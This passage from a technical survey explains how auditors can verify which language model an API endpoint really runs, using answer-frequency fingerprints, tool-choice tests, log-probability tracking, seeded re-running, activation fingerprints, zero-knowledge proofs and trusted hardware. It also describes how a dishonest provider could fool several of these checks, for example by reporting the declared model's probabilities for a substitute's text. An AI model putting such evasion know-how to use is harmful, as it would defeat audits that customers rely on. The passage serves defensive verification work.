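When asked for a random number, language models give some numbers more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this bias as a fingerprint to identify models. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

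The auditor asks the question many times and compares how often each answer appears. Suppose she asks an endpoint and three reference models 100 times each. The counts below are invented.

| Answer | Endpoint | Declared model | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 42 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 47 | 70 | 10 | 65 | 0 |
| 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Bruckner measures the distance between two sets of frequencies P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

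JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here H(P) = −Σ p · log₂ p is the entropy of P, which is zero if every answer is the same and grows as the answers spread out. The divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical, because averaging them changes nothing, and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Averaging the frequencies for the endpoint and the declared model gives 30, 30 and 40 percent, with an entropy of 1.571. Their separate entropies are 1.157 and 1.361, which average 1.259, so the divergence is about 0.31. The same calculation gives about 0.003 for model B and exactly 1 for model C. The endpoint behaves much more like model B than like the declared model, though a model missing from the table could fit just as well.

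A single question isn't enough, because many models give the same number most often. Bruckner used ten tasks, including naming a colour, a city or an animal, and flipping a coin. He asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times, and averaged the 40 divergences. He collected fingerprints for 165 models through OpenRouter for $34.44 in total.

To measure accuracy, he split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with those of other models. The median distance was 0.140 within a model and 0.463 between models. He then looked for the cut-off at which the test wrongly rejects honest claims as often as it wrongly accepts false ones. With all 40 combinations of task and language, both error rates were 7.3 percent. They rose to 10.6 percent with eight combinations, or about 120 requests, and to 23.3 percent with one.

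An error rate of 7.3 percent may be acceptable for checking one declared name, but it causes trouble when the auditor wants to find a name. If she compares an endpoint with all 165 models, about 12 of the 164 wrong ones will pass on average. She can pick the closest, but Bruckner found that a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family only 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. (The models included some with few close relatives, and one of his "families" was a mixture of unrelated developers.)

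Bruckner's fingerprints also changed with the company running the model. For 34 pairs of companies serving the same model, the median distance was 0.227, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5 percent of comparisons between different models. One of the ten, GPT-4 from OpenAI and from Microsoft's Azure, had a distance of 0.392, which is below the median for different models, so Bruckner's claim that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do is too strong. The largest distance, 0.716, was between two hosts of Llama-3.2-3B. A hidden system prompt is one possible cause, since Wang and colleagues found about 25 unexplained tokens in the input of an OpenRouter endpoint for that model.

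The method has two further weaknesses. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because reasoning may change which number they pick, so his results don't cover many of the most capable models. He also argues that a provider couldn't recognise the questions because an auditor can reword them endlessly, but he hasn't tested whether reworded questions produce the same fingerprint.

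### Which tool does the model choose?

AgentProv, a test by Wang and colleagues, examines which tools a model chooses, a habit that matters more in coding agents and other software that acts for the user. Developers train models to use tools, and each model ends up with its own preferences. In one test case, the model has to email a short greeting and can choose between equivalent tools with names based on Gmail, Outlook and a generic mail server.

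To isolate these preferences, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the tools each time and gave them descriptions of equal length. They kept hints of any particular product out of the requests. They counted calling no tool, or producing a broken call, as a choice too.

Write p(k, a) for the share of the reference model's answers in situation k that choose tool a, and q(k, a) for the endpoint's share. With K situations, the distance is

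T = (1/K²) · Σₖ Σₐ (p(k, a) − q(k, a))²

A permutation test then checks whether T is larger than expected by chance. The full audit takes 1,000 requests and usually costs less than a dollar.

AgentProv, the equality test and the rank-based test all caught every substitute in the 630 pairs of models mentioned earlier. AgentProv did better on the 15 combinations with altered system prompts, where its false positive rate was 7 percent, against 67 and 53 percent for the two text tests. In another experiment, instructions typical of an agent framework made AgentProv wrongly reject two of six models, the equality test four, and the rank-based test all six.

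The researchers also compared nine open-model endpoints on OpenRouter with copies they ran themselves. AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test accepted two, and the equality test accepted one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests hidden prompts. AgentProv accepted four of those five, which is consistent with the text tests reacting to the prompts. But nobody outside the companies running the endpoints knows what they were running, so AgentProv may also have missed some real differences. In a controlled experiment, it accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests rejected, and all three tests accepted 8-bit copies.

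Wang and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini imitate GPT-4o's tool choices, first with a system prompt describing GPT-4o's overall preferences and then with one giving examples of its choices. Both prompts moved GPT-4o-mini's choices further from GPT-4o's. The test still distinguished the 12 models they tried when they replaced the tools' names with random strings, so its success doesn't depend on familiar product names.

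AgentProv checks a declared name and doesn't search for the true one, but the distances it measures between models contain some information about ancestry. In seven of the eight families with several members, models were roughly two to three times closer to their relatives than to other families. The exception was Hermes, which Nous Research makes by further training other companies' models. Each Hermes model was closer to the model it was built from than to the other Hermes models.

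### From resemblance to identity

A close match to another model can mislead an auditor. Hermes, for example, was built from Llama, so a Hermes endpoint should resemble Llama. An auditor could mistake that resemblance for evidence that the provider is serving plain Llama. Two models can also be alike because one was trained on the other's answers or because both were trained on the same text.

Sun and colleagues showed that training text can strongly affect how well a classifier tells models apart. They took versions of Llama and Gemma without any chat training and trained both on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. This reduced a classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two from 96.5 percent to 59.8 percent, not far above guessing. They also trained two identical copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier distinguished these copies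 with 98.9 percent accuracy.

Models with no common ancestor can therefore resemble each other, while closely related models may not. Bruckner found that Nemotron Super 49B, a Llama model that Nvidia had trained further, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used *LLMmap* to trace 22 derived models to their parents. *LLMmap* ranked the correct parent first in only 5 cases and among the top three in 11.

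Bruckner's most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The distance between them was 0.141, almost the same as the median distance between two halves of one model's answers. Writer may have built Palmyra from Qwen, or the two may be alike for another reason. Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. Even if Palmyra is a version of Qwen, this isn't substitution in the sense used here, because a customer who asked for Palmyra X5 would have received it. The customer might still have a complaint about how the company described the model's origin.

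The forwarding allegations raise the same difficulty. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Kimi may resemble Claude even when no request leaves Moonshot's servers. A match with Claude is then much weaker evidence than it would be for an unrelated model. The reasoning can be written as

odds after the test = odds before × P(match | candidate is answering) / P(match | declared model is answering).

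Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Claude is answering instead of the declared model. Claude matches on her test in 95 of 100 audits. If the declared model is unrelated to Claude and matches in 1 of 100, a match raises her estimate to 91 percent. If the declared model learned from Claude and matches in 60 of 100, a match raises her estimate only to 15 percent.

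If she has a reference copy, she can measure the second probability by running the same test on it, as she can with replies such as "I am Claude". The library should also contain the declared model's relatives and earlier versions, or she may mistake one of them for a more distant model.

She can then collect new answers from the suggested model and compare them with the endpoint's in an equality test. For example, GLM-4-9B's weights are public, so anyone could check whether the endpoints sold as GPT-5 in the shadow API study were running GLM-4-9B. A clear rejection would show that GLM was only the nearest entry in the library, unless a hidden system prompt or another setting had changed the answers. A pass would strengthen the match if the test used enough answers to tell GLM from closely related models, but it wouldn't rule out a quantised copy.

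Token counts can help rule out candidate models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) sends 30 texts, including Chinese, source code and emoji, to two endpoints and subtracts one endpoint's reported input token count from the other's. A hidden prompt shifts every difference by the same amount, so the method counts how many texts share the most common difference. If few do, the endpoints probably split text differently and run different models. If all 30 do, the endpoints may still run different models that share a tokeniser, as models from one family often do.

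A customer who knows which model was substituted still knows little about where her request went. If the model is open, the provider could have run it on its own machines, and her data may never have left them. If it is closed, the request must normally have reached the model's developer or a company the developer allows to host it.

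## What can token probabilities and computed proofs add?

An auditor can learn much more from each answer if the endpoint returns log probabilities, or if the provider supplies evidence of the computation. But she has to allow for rounding errors and find out which weights the evidence refers to.

### What log probabilities reveal

Suppose the endpoint answers the earlier prompt, which calls for a colour and an animal, with "red fox" and gives a log probability for each token. The auditor feeds the same prompt and answer to her reference copy, which computes its own log probabilities for those two tokens. She repeats this on another type of graphics processor (GPU) to see how much the numbers vary when the model stays the same. The figures here are invented.

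| Token | Endpoint | Reference copy | Reference copy on another GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | −0.92 (40%) | −0.51 (60%) | −0.52 |
| fox | −1.39 (25%) | −0.69 (50%) | −0.68 |

The reference copy's log probabilities vary by 0.01 between runs, but the endpoint's differ from them by 0.41 and 0.70. Either the endpoint is running another model or something else has changed, such as a hidden system prompt. The auditor could have learned almost nothing from the text alone, because both often answer "red fox". She would need about 100 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting from text that the endpoint chooses "red" 40 percent of the time instead of 60. If the probabilities were 59 and 60 percent, she would need about 38,000 from each. The log probabilities would then differ by 0.017, which she might detect by averaging a few requests.

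Log probabilities also rule out an unusual temperature as an innocent explanation for a mismatch. They are normally calculated at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the provider uses to pick tokens.

Token probabilities also help detect partial substitution. If the two models' probabilities differ by much more than the noise, a single answer from the substitute is enough to expose it. If the substitute answers 10 percent of requests, an auditor who sends 29 has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one of its answers.

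Log probabilities can even reveal the number format of the raw scores behind them. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses the fact that software turns a model's raw scores into log probabilities by subtracting the same constant from each. Suppose a crude format could store only multiples of 0.25. If the log probabilities were −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028, adding 0.028 to each would give −0.5, −1.25 and −2, which are all multiples of 0.25. With 20 log probabilities from one request, the method could reliably distinguish 32-bit, 8-bit and two kinds of 16-bit numbers. It showed that GPT-4 used 32-bit scores and GPT-4o used 16-bit ones. The format of the scores doesn't establish how precisely a provider stores the weights, because software can unpack 4-bit weights and still calculate the scores in 16 bits.

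Checks based on token probabilities assume that the provider reports those probabilities honestly. A dishonest provider could generate text with a substitute model, run that text through the declared model and return the declared model's log probabilities.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Generating each token takes a huge number of additions, which a GPU splits into groups and runs in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together.

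A customer's log probabilities can change because other people are using the service. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even at a temperature of 0. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment from that work in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.

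Most of this variation isn't random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran open models on rented Nvidia GPUs and got bit-for-bit identical results as long as the chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only exception was software for certain quantised weights, which added numbers in whatever order parts of the chip finished. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system built for reproducible answers, reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly. Between two generations of chip, the model's scores differed by about 0.0000001.

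Cankaya also found that quantisation and numerical precision changed the results most, followed by the software that computes attention (one part of the model) and the type of chip. Batch size had one of the smaller effects. This is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that a quantised copy usually differs from the original by more than the noise.

### Does the noise defeat the method?

Cai and colleagues wrote in the April 2025 version of their paper that log probabilities, where available, offer stronger guarantees than text. In the later version, they wrote that the nondeterminism of production services defeats methods based on log probabilities.

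Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with the noise by averaging it. They send an endpoint the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They repeat this ten times, do the same again later, and calculate

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later sets, and n is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test then decides whether the endpoint has changed.

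To test the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them slightly, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They mixed their requests with other traffic to create realistic noise from batching. The table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that an altered copy scores higher than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

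| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so tracking's overall lead is uncertain, but its sensitivity to small changes is clearer. Tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the equality test detected deletion only when half the weights were gone. Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less was hard to detect with all three methods.

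Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They raised an alarm only when S was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, all but three in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Nobody has confirmed what happened in any of the 37 cases, and at least one was probably a superficial change in how the software converted tokens to text.

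These results show that an auditor can notice when an endpoint has changed despite noise in its log probabilities, although the noise makes it useless to check whether two sets are exactly equal. Checking an endpoint against a reference copy is harder, because if the provider uses a different chip or different software, the resulting gap doesn't average out. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest set-up of a Qwen model differed from their reference about as much as a set-up that stored some intermediate results in 8 bits. To catch such small changes without accusing honest providers, an auditor needs to know a good deal about the provider's machines.

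### Which endpoints return them?

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter for log probabilities, and 164 (23 percent) returned them. These included all the xAI models available there, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many endpoints for open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Most returned 20 values for each token, xAI returned eight, and Azure and Fireworks returned five.

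An auditor's access can change without notice. On 24 September 2025, within an hour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens. One-token checks became impossible through OpenRouter but still worked on OpenAI's own API. Providers also have a legitimate reason to be cautious about exposing log probabilities, because researchers have used them to infer a closed model's internal dimensions and copy one of its layers.

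### Re-running an answer with the same random seed

A provider that shares its random seed makes its answers much easier to check. The seed is the number from which software generates its supposedly random choices, so two computers with the same seed make the same choices. Karvonen and colleagues designed their method, Token-DiFR, for a common way of picking tokens, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and selects the token with the highest total.

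Suppose the model gives "blue" a score of 2.00 and "red" 1.60, and the seed produces random numbers of 0.10 and 0.90. The totals are 2.10 and 2.50, so an honest provider should return "red". The auditor repeats the calculation with her reference copy and the same seed, then measures how far the returned token fell short of the winner:

δ = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T · g꜀)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its random number, T is the temperature, v is the token the auditor's copy selects, and c is the token the provider returned. If the provider returned "red", δ is 0, and if it returned "blue", δ is 0.40. A rounding error can change which token is selected only when two totals are nearly equal, and then δ is tiny. The auditor averages δ over many tokens, capping extreme values, and compares the result with averages from set-ups she knows to be honest.

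The provider only has to use and disclose the seed. The auditor needs the weights, but she can feed in the whole text at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer again token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between machines running the declared set-up. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, even when judged only at false positive rates of 1 percent or less. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of intermediate results. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the auditor had to allow for several types of GPU. The experiment's four main faults didn't include 8-bit weights, which text-based tests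 often miss.

A shared seed also helps an auditor detect substitutions that are disguised to pass simpler checks. Without the seed, she can measure how unlikely the returned tokens are under her reference copy of the model. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantised copy until its tokens were, on average, as unlikely as the original's, and this check then did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR, which uses the shared seed, still detected the quantised copy.

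Customers of open models can use a version of the method without the provider's help. At a temperature of 0, generation uses no random numbers, so the provider has no seed to share. Rounding errors still rule out an exact comparison of the text, but δ allows for them because it stays tiny when two tokens nearly tie.

If the provider shares seeds for all its traffic, the auditor can choose which answers to check after they have been sent, when it is too late for the provider to switch to the declared model for the audit. If a substitute model answers 5 percent of requests, a random sample of 59 answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the substitute. Short answers, however, may contain too few tokens to determine whether the declared model produced them.

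Cankaya proposes removing the statistical margin. If the provider also records the batch size, one extra number for each step of the computation, the auditor can reproduce the result exactly, and any difference means something in the declared set-up is wrong. The auditor doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs. Cankaya tested it mostly on separate parts of a small Qwen model, with one complete pass through the model, which is a much smaller task than auditing a large commercial service. Another approach is to force the software to round the same way at every batch size. According to Cankaya, an early version slowed servers by about 20 percent, although DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own.

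### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Between reading a prompt and choosing a token, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. They carry more information than the token itself, because they can differ even when two models choose the same token. Sending them all would take thousands of numbers per token, so researchers have looked for ways to compress them.

In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider encodes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, with their positions, in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor runs the finished text through her own copy of the declared model and checks whether the same positions hold similar values. *TOPLOC* reports that this detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100 percent accuracy and no false positives.

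Karvonen and colleagues dispute that *TOPLOC* can detect small changes such as quantisation. They say its single threshold for all models misses them. When they instead trained a separate detector for each model on the same fingerprints, the detectors recognised 4-bit weights from relatively few tokens. The fingerprints therefore seem to contain enough information to detect these changes, and the disagreement is mainly about the threshold.

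Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a few random weighted sums. The provider and auditor use a shared seed to generate the same table of random weights, P, with perhaps eight rows and a column for each activation. The provider sends a fingerprint, f = P · a, where a is its list of activations. The auditor computes a fingerprint from her own activations and measures the distance between the two. Random weighted sums roughly preserve distances, so models with very different activations will usually have very different fingerprints. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit model weights almost perfectly. In the hardest case, where the two sides used different GPUs and the only change was storing intermediate results in 8 bits, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token to match the accuracy that *TOPLOC* reached with 32.

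*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC. The developers of INTELLECT-2 trained it with the help of computers they didn't control, so they had to check that those computers ran the model. Each computer sent fingerprints with its answers. The developers could check these up to 100 times faster than the computer had produced the answers, and could save more time by checking only a random sample. The operators didn't know which answers would be checked and lost their reward if a check failed, so they had little incentive to cheat.

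*SVIP*, a protocol published in 2024, lets a customer check which model a provider is using without running the model herself. A trusted party with access to the model first trains some small networks and gives the customer a secret. She sends her prompt with a code derived from the secret. The provider feeds the code and the model's activations into one of the small networks and returns the result, which she compares with the value she computes from the secret. Its developers reported that it missed fewer than 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly rejected fewer than 3 percent of answers from the declared model, and that each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

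Fingerprints have a weakness that Token-DiFR doesn't share. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, they show that the declared model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could let a cheap model write the answer and then run it through the declared model to produce a valid fingerprint. This extra step would reduce the provider's savings, though not eliminate them as the researchers argue, because processing a finished text is much faster than generating it. A provider that forwards requests to Claude to collect training data, as Moonshot allegedly did, isn't trying to save computing, and it could pass the check by running Claude's answer through its own model. An auditor with the seed would probably catch this, because Claude's words would rarely be the ones that the declared model and the seed select.

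### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these re-running methods require someone other than the provider to have the weights, which developers of closed models rarely allow. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights.

The provider first makes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It can put the weights and a secret random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. Changing even one weight changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that produce the same one. The provider has to publish the code before it answers any requests. Otherwise it could answer with a cheaper model and later supply a valid proof about that model's weights.

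Gong, Liu and Li (2026) describe the remaining steps in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. The provider publishes the model's architecture, which specifies its layers and their sizes. For a prompt x, the provider returns an answer y and a proof π. The customer then runs a checking program on the architecture, the prompt, the answer, the commitment and the proof. The program accepts only if the provider knows weights that match the commitment and produce y from x in the published architecture.

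Random tests can make checking a computation take far less work than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and each table has 4,096 rows and columns. The ordinary method takes about 69 billion individual multiplications. A checker can choose a random list of numbers r and compare A · (B · r) with C · r, which takes about 50 million. A wrong C will almost certainly fail this test. Proof systems apply related tests to the whole model, with extra steps to keep the weights hidden.

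Computing these proofs is very slow for the provider. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 986 seconds to commit to a model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Gong and colleagues report that the proof is about 200 kilobytes. A later system, zkGPT, takes under half a minute, but for GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. Another system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026), which is aimed at model substitution, builds its proof layer by layer. It needs no secret set-up that customers would have to trust, and its proofs grow very slowly as the computation gets larger. However, a powerful quantum computer could break them.

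Karvonen and colleagues also repeat an estimate that, for an answer of 2,000 tokens, zkLLM would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. This is probably much too high, because the provider has to commit to the weights only once, and a single pass over a finished answer gives the model's scores at every position. But even 13 minutes, the estimate's proving time per token, is far too long to wait for each answer.

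Proving a random sample is more realistic. A provider can answer at normal speed and later produce proofs for the answers the auditor selects. The provider couldn't produce a valid proof for a substituted answer, so if it substituted 10 percent of its answers, 29 proofs would again give the auditor a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. At zkLLM's speed, the 29 proofs would take about six and a half hours to compute.

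These proofs have practically no statistical error, but they tolerate no numerical noise, so the provider has to use whole-number arithmetic with published rounding rules and fix the random seed in advance. If the provider normally serves a floating-point version of the model, a few answers may differ from those of the whole-number version it can prove.

### Which weights did the provider commit to?

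Gong and colleagues state that a valid proof ties an answer to the committed weights, not to any outside reference model. The commitment is only a code and doesn't contain the model's name, so a provider could advertise version 2 of a model and commit to version 1, which has the same architecture. Every answer would come from version 1, and every proof would be valid. The provider could do the same with a fine-tuned copy or with weights it had rounded to save money.

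Someone therefore has to confirm that the commitment matches the declared model. This is simple for an open model, because anyone can download the official weights, calculate the commitment (if the provider discloses the random number it used) and compare it with the provider's. But an auditor who has the weights can usually check the answers by re-running the model, which takes much less computation than a proof. Proofs are therefore most useful for closed models, where it is also hardest to confirm that the commitment matches.

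The developer of a closed model could publish a commitment when it releases the model. Customers could then check that an authorised host uses the model matching that commitment, but they would still rely on the developer's word that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. An outside evaluator could reduce this reliance by computing the commitment from the same weights it tested and signing a statement that it had done so. The trusted hardware described in the next section offers another way to link the commitment to the advertised model.

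Even without such a link, a developer that serves its own model could publish a commitment at launch and follow it with regular proofs. These would show that the weights hadn't changed since launch, but not that they were the right ones at launch.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Numerical noise | Can closed weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities against a reference copy | Log probabilities and the weights | One pass of the reference copy per answer | Needs a margin based on honest set-ups | No |
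| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | About $0.14 a year per endpoint | Averages it out, but also flags new chips or software | Yes, apart from some leaked details |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, and the seed unless the temperature is 0 | Nothing extra for the provider, one pass for the auditor | Tolerates it, but can miss the smallest changes | Only if a trusted auditor holds them |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | Typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, and one pass for the auditor | Tolerates it with a suitable threshold | Only if a trusted auditor holds them |
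| *SVIP* | A secret, and a small network's output from the provider | Under 0.01 seconds per check, after training | Tolerates it, with some errors | From customers, but not from the trusted party |
| Exact re-running | The weights, the seed, the batch size and details of the chips and software | One recorded number per step, and a full re-run | No tolerance | Only if a trusted auditor holds them |
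| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment and a proof | About 13 minutes per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model | No tolerance | Yes |

A customer can use log probability tracking today wherever the endpoint returns log probabilities, and Token-DiFR at a temperature of 0 wherever the weights are public. The remaining methods require the provider to adopt them. Even a valid proof can't rule out that the provider also sent the prompt to another company.

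## Can hardware prove which model ran?

A provider can also show which weights it used by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor. This is far faster than computing a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer has to trust the company that made the processor.

On today's servers, the environment is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system that runs on the provider's computer in memory that the processor encrypts. The provider can start or stop this machine, but the provider's other software can't read or change what is inside. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large models run mostly on GPUs, so Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its recent data-centre GPUs to extend the protection to the GPU.

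### From start-up to a signed answer

Cai and colleagues explain in an appendix how to build an endpoint that customers can check in this way. When the machine starts, its firmware hashes the core of the operating system, the first files it loads and the start-up command to produce a code called a measurement. One of those first files is a program that checks the rest of the disk, so the measurement covers all the installed software. A provider could hide a substitution in anything the measurement left out. For example, some server programs can quantise a model while loading it, and a provider could switch this on by adding a few characters to a command. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the measurement includes the start-up commands as well as the software packages.

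The weights are very large files that usually arrive separately, so the measured software hashes them before loading the model. In the same design, it compares the hashes of the weights, tokeniser and configuration with expected values and does not start the model if any differ. Without this step, a provider could run the published software unmodified but load a cheaper model's weights.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves time by hashing the weights only once, at start-up, so the customer relies on the software not to swap them later. Someone therefore has to read that software, because its hash alone shows only that the program hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues conclude that the server program must be open source, although the weights can stay secret.

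The GPU produces its own attestation. In the design from *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the measured software verifies that attestation and checks that confidential mode is on before starting the model, so the customer needs to check only one report. If nobody checked the GPU, the provider could run it in ordinary mode and read or alter the data on the GPU.

The customer now asks for an attestation and sends a nonce, a random number that she uses only once. The environment has already generated a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. The processor signs a report with another key, which is built into the chip:

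report = Sign(measurement, hash of the weights, public key, nonce)

The nonce shows that the report is new. Without it, the provider could save a report from a day when the machine ran the declared model and show it to customers for months afterwards.

The customer uses the chip maker's certificate to check that a genuine chip signed the report. Without this check, the provider could write the report itself and sign it with its own key. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary signed receipts, which come from the provider the customer suspects.

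Next she compares the hashes in the report with published values. As with the commitments in the previous section, anyone can compute the right hash for an open model, but for a closed one she can only check that the hash stays the same. Without this comparison, she might accept a genuine report about a program that doesn't do what the provider declared.

Finally, she encrypts her request with the public key in the report, so that only the attested machine can read it. Cai and colleagues show an example endpoint that publishes the hash of its encryption key next to its measurement. If the key weren't tied to the report, the provider could keep one machine running the declared model to answer attestation requests and send her prompts to another.

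Some designs also sign every answer. Hardware attestation is slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses it once to certify a signing key, then signs each answer with that key. The signature covers the model, the input and the output. If it left out the input, a reseller could get an answer from Claude, tell the declared model to repeat it word for word, and pass on a valid signature.

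### How much does it slow the model down?

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100. With one request at a time, the first token took 71 milliseconds instead of 65, and throughput fell by 15 percent, from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 79 milliseconds instead of 68, but throughput fell by only 3 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. The 3 percent figure is more relevant to a busy provider that charges by the token.

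Later results vary widely. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped models in and out of one H100's memory. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential computing, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 percent, mainly because the machine had to encrypt and decrypt the weights each time it loaded a model.

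In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) kept one model loaded, as most large services would. The protection lengthened the wait for the first token by 22 percent for Mistral-7B and 28 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent respectively. They report drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the lower throughput. They had switched off Secure Boot, which checks start-up software, so they measured a machine without its full protection.

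The most detailed study, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), covers Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs and much larger models. They ran each test on the same computer with the protection on and off.

| GPUs and software | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
| One, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
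| Four, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% |
| Eight, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Eight, modified software, answers of 256 tokens | MiniMax-M2.7 | 14% |
| Eight, modified software, prompts of 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.5-397B | 11% |
| Eight, modified software, prompts of 32,000 tokens | Qwen3.5-397B | 2% |

Asad and Grunseid found that the delay comes from encrypted communication between chips, and that the protection hardly affects the calculations. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and a small Qwen model needed about 185 commands per generation step, which added more than two milliseconds to each step. On the standard software in the first row, the GPU also had to wait while the machine copied each new token back to the main processor. Bundling the commands and copying in the background removed nearly all of the delay.

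Software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. For MiniMax-M2.7, most of that overhead comes from processing the prompt, so the performance loss is large for short answers and almost disappears for long ones.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works. But their explanation accounts for much of the disagreement between studies, since a provider that keeps one model loaded, serves many customers at once and uses modified software avoids most of the delays.

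### What can outsiders check in real services?

The best-documented deployment is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple uses for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, the customer's device encrypts each request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry from that log without detection. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so customers may use a release for weeks before any outsider can inspect it.

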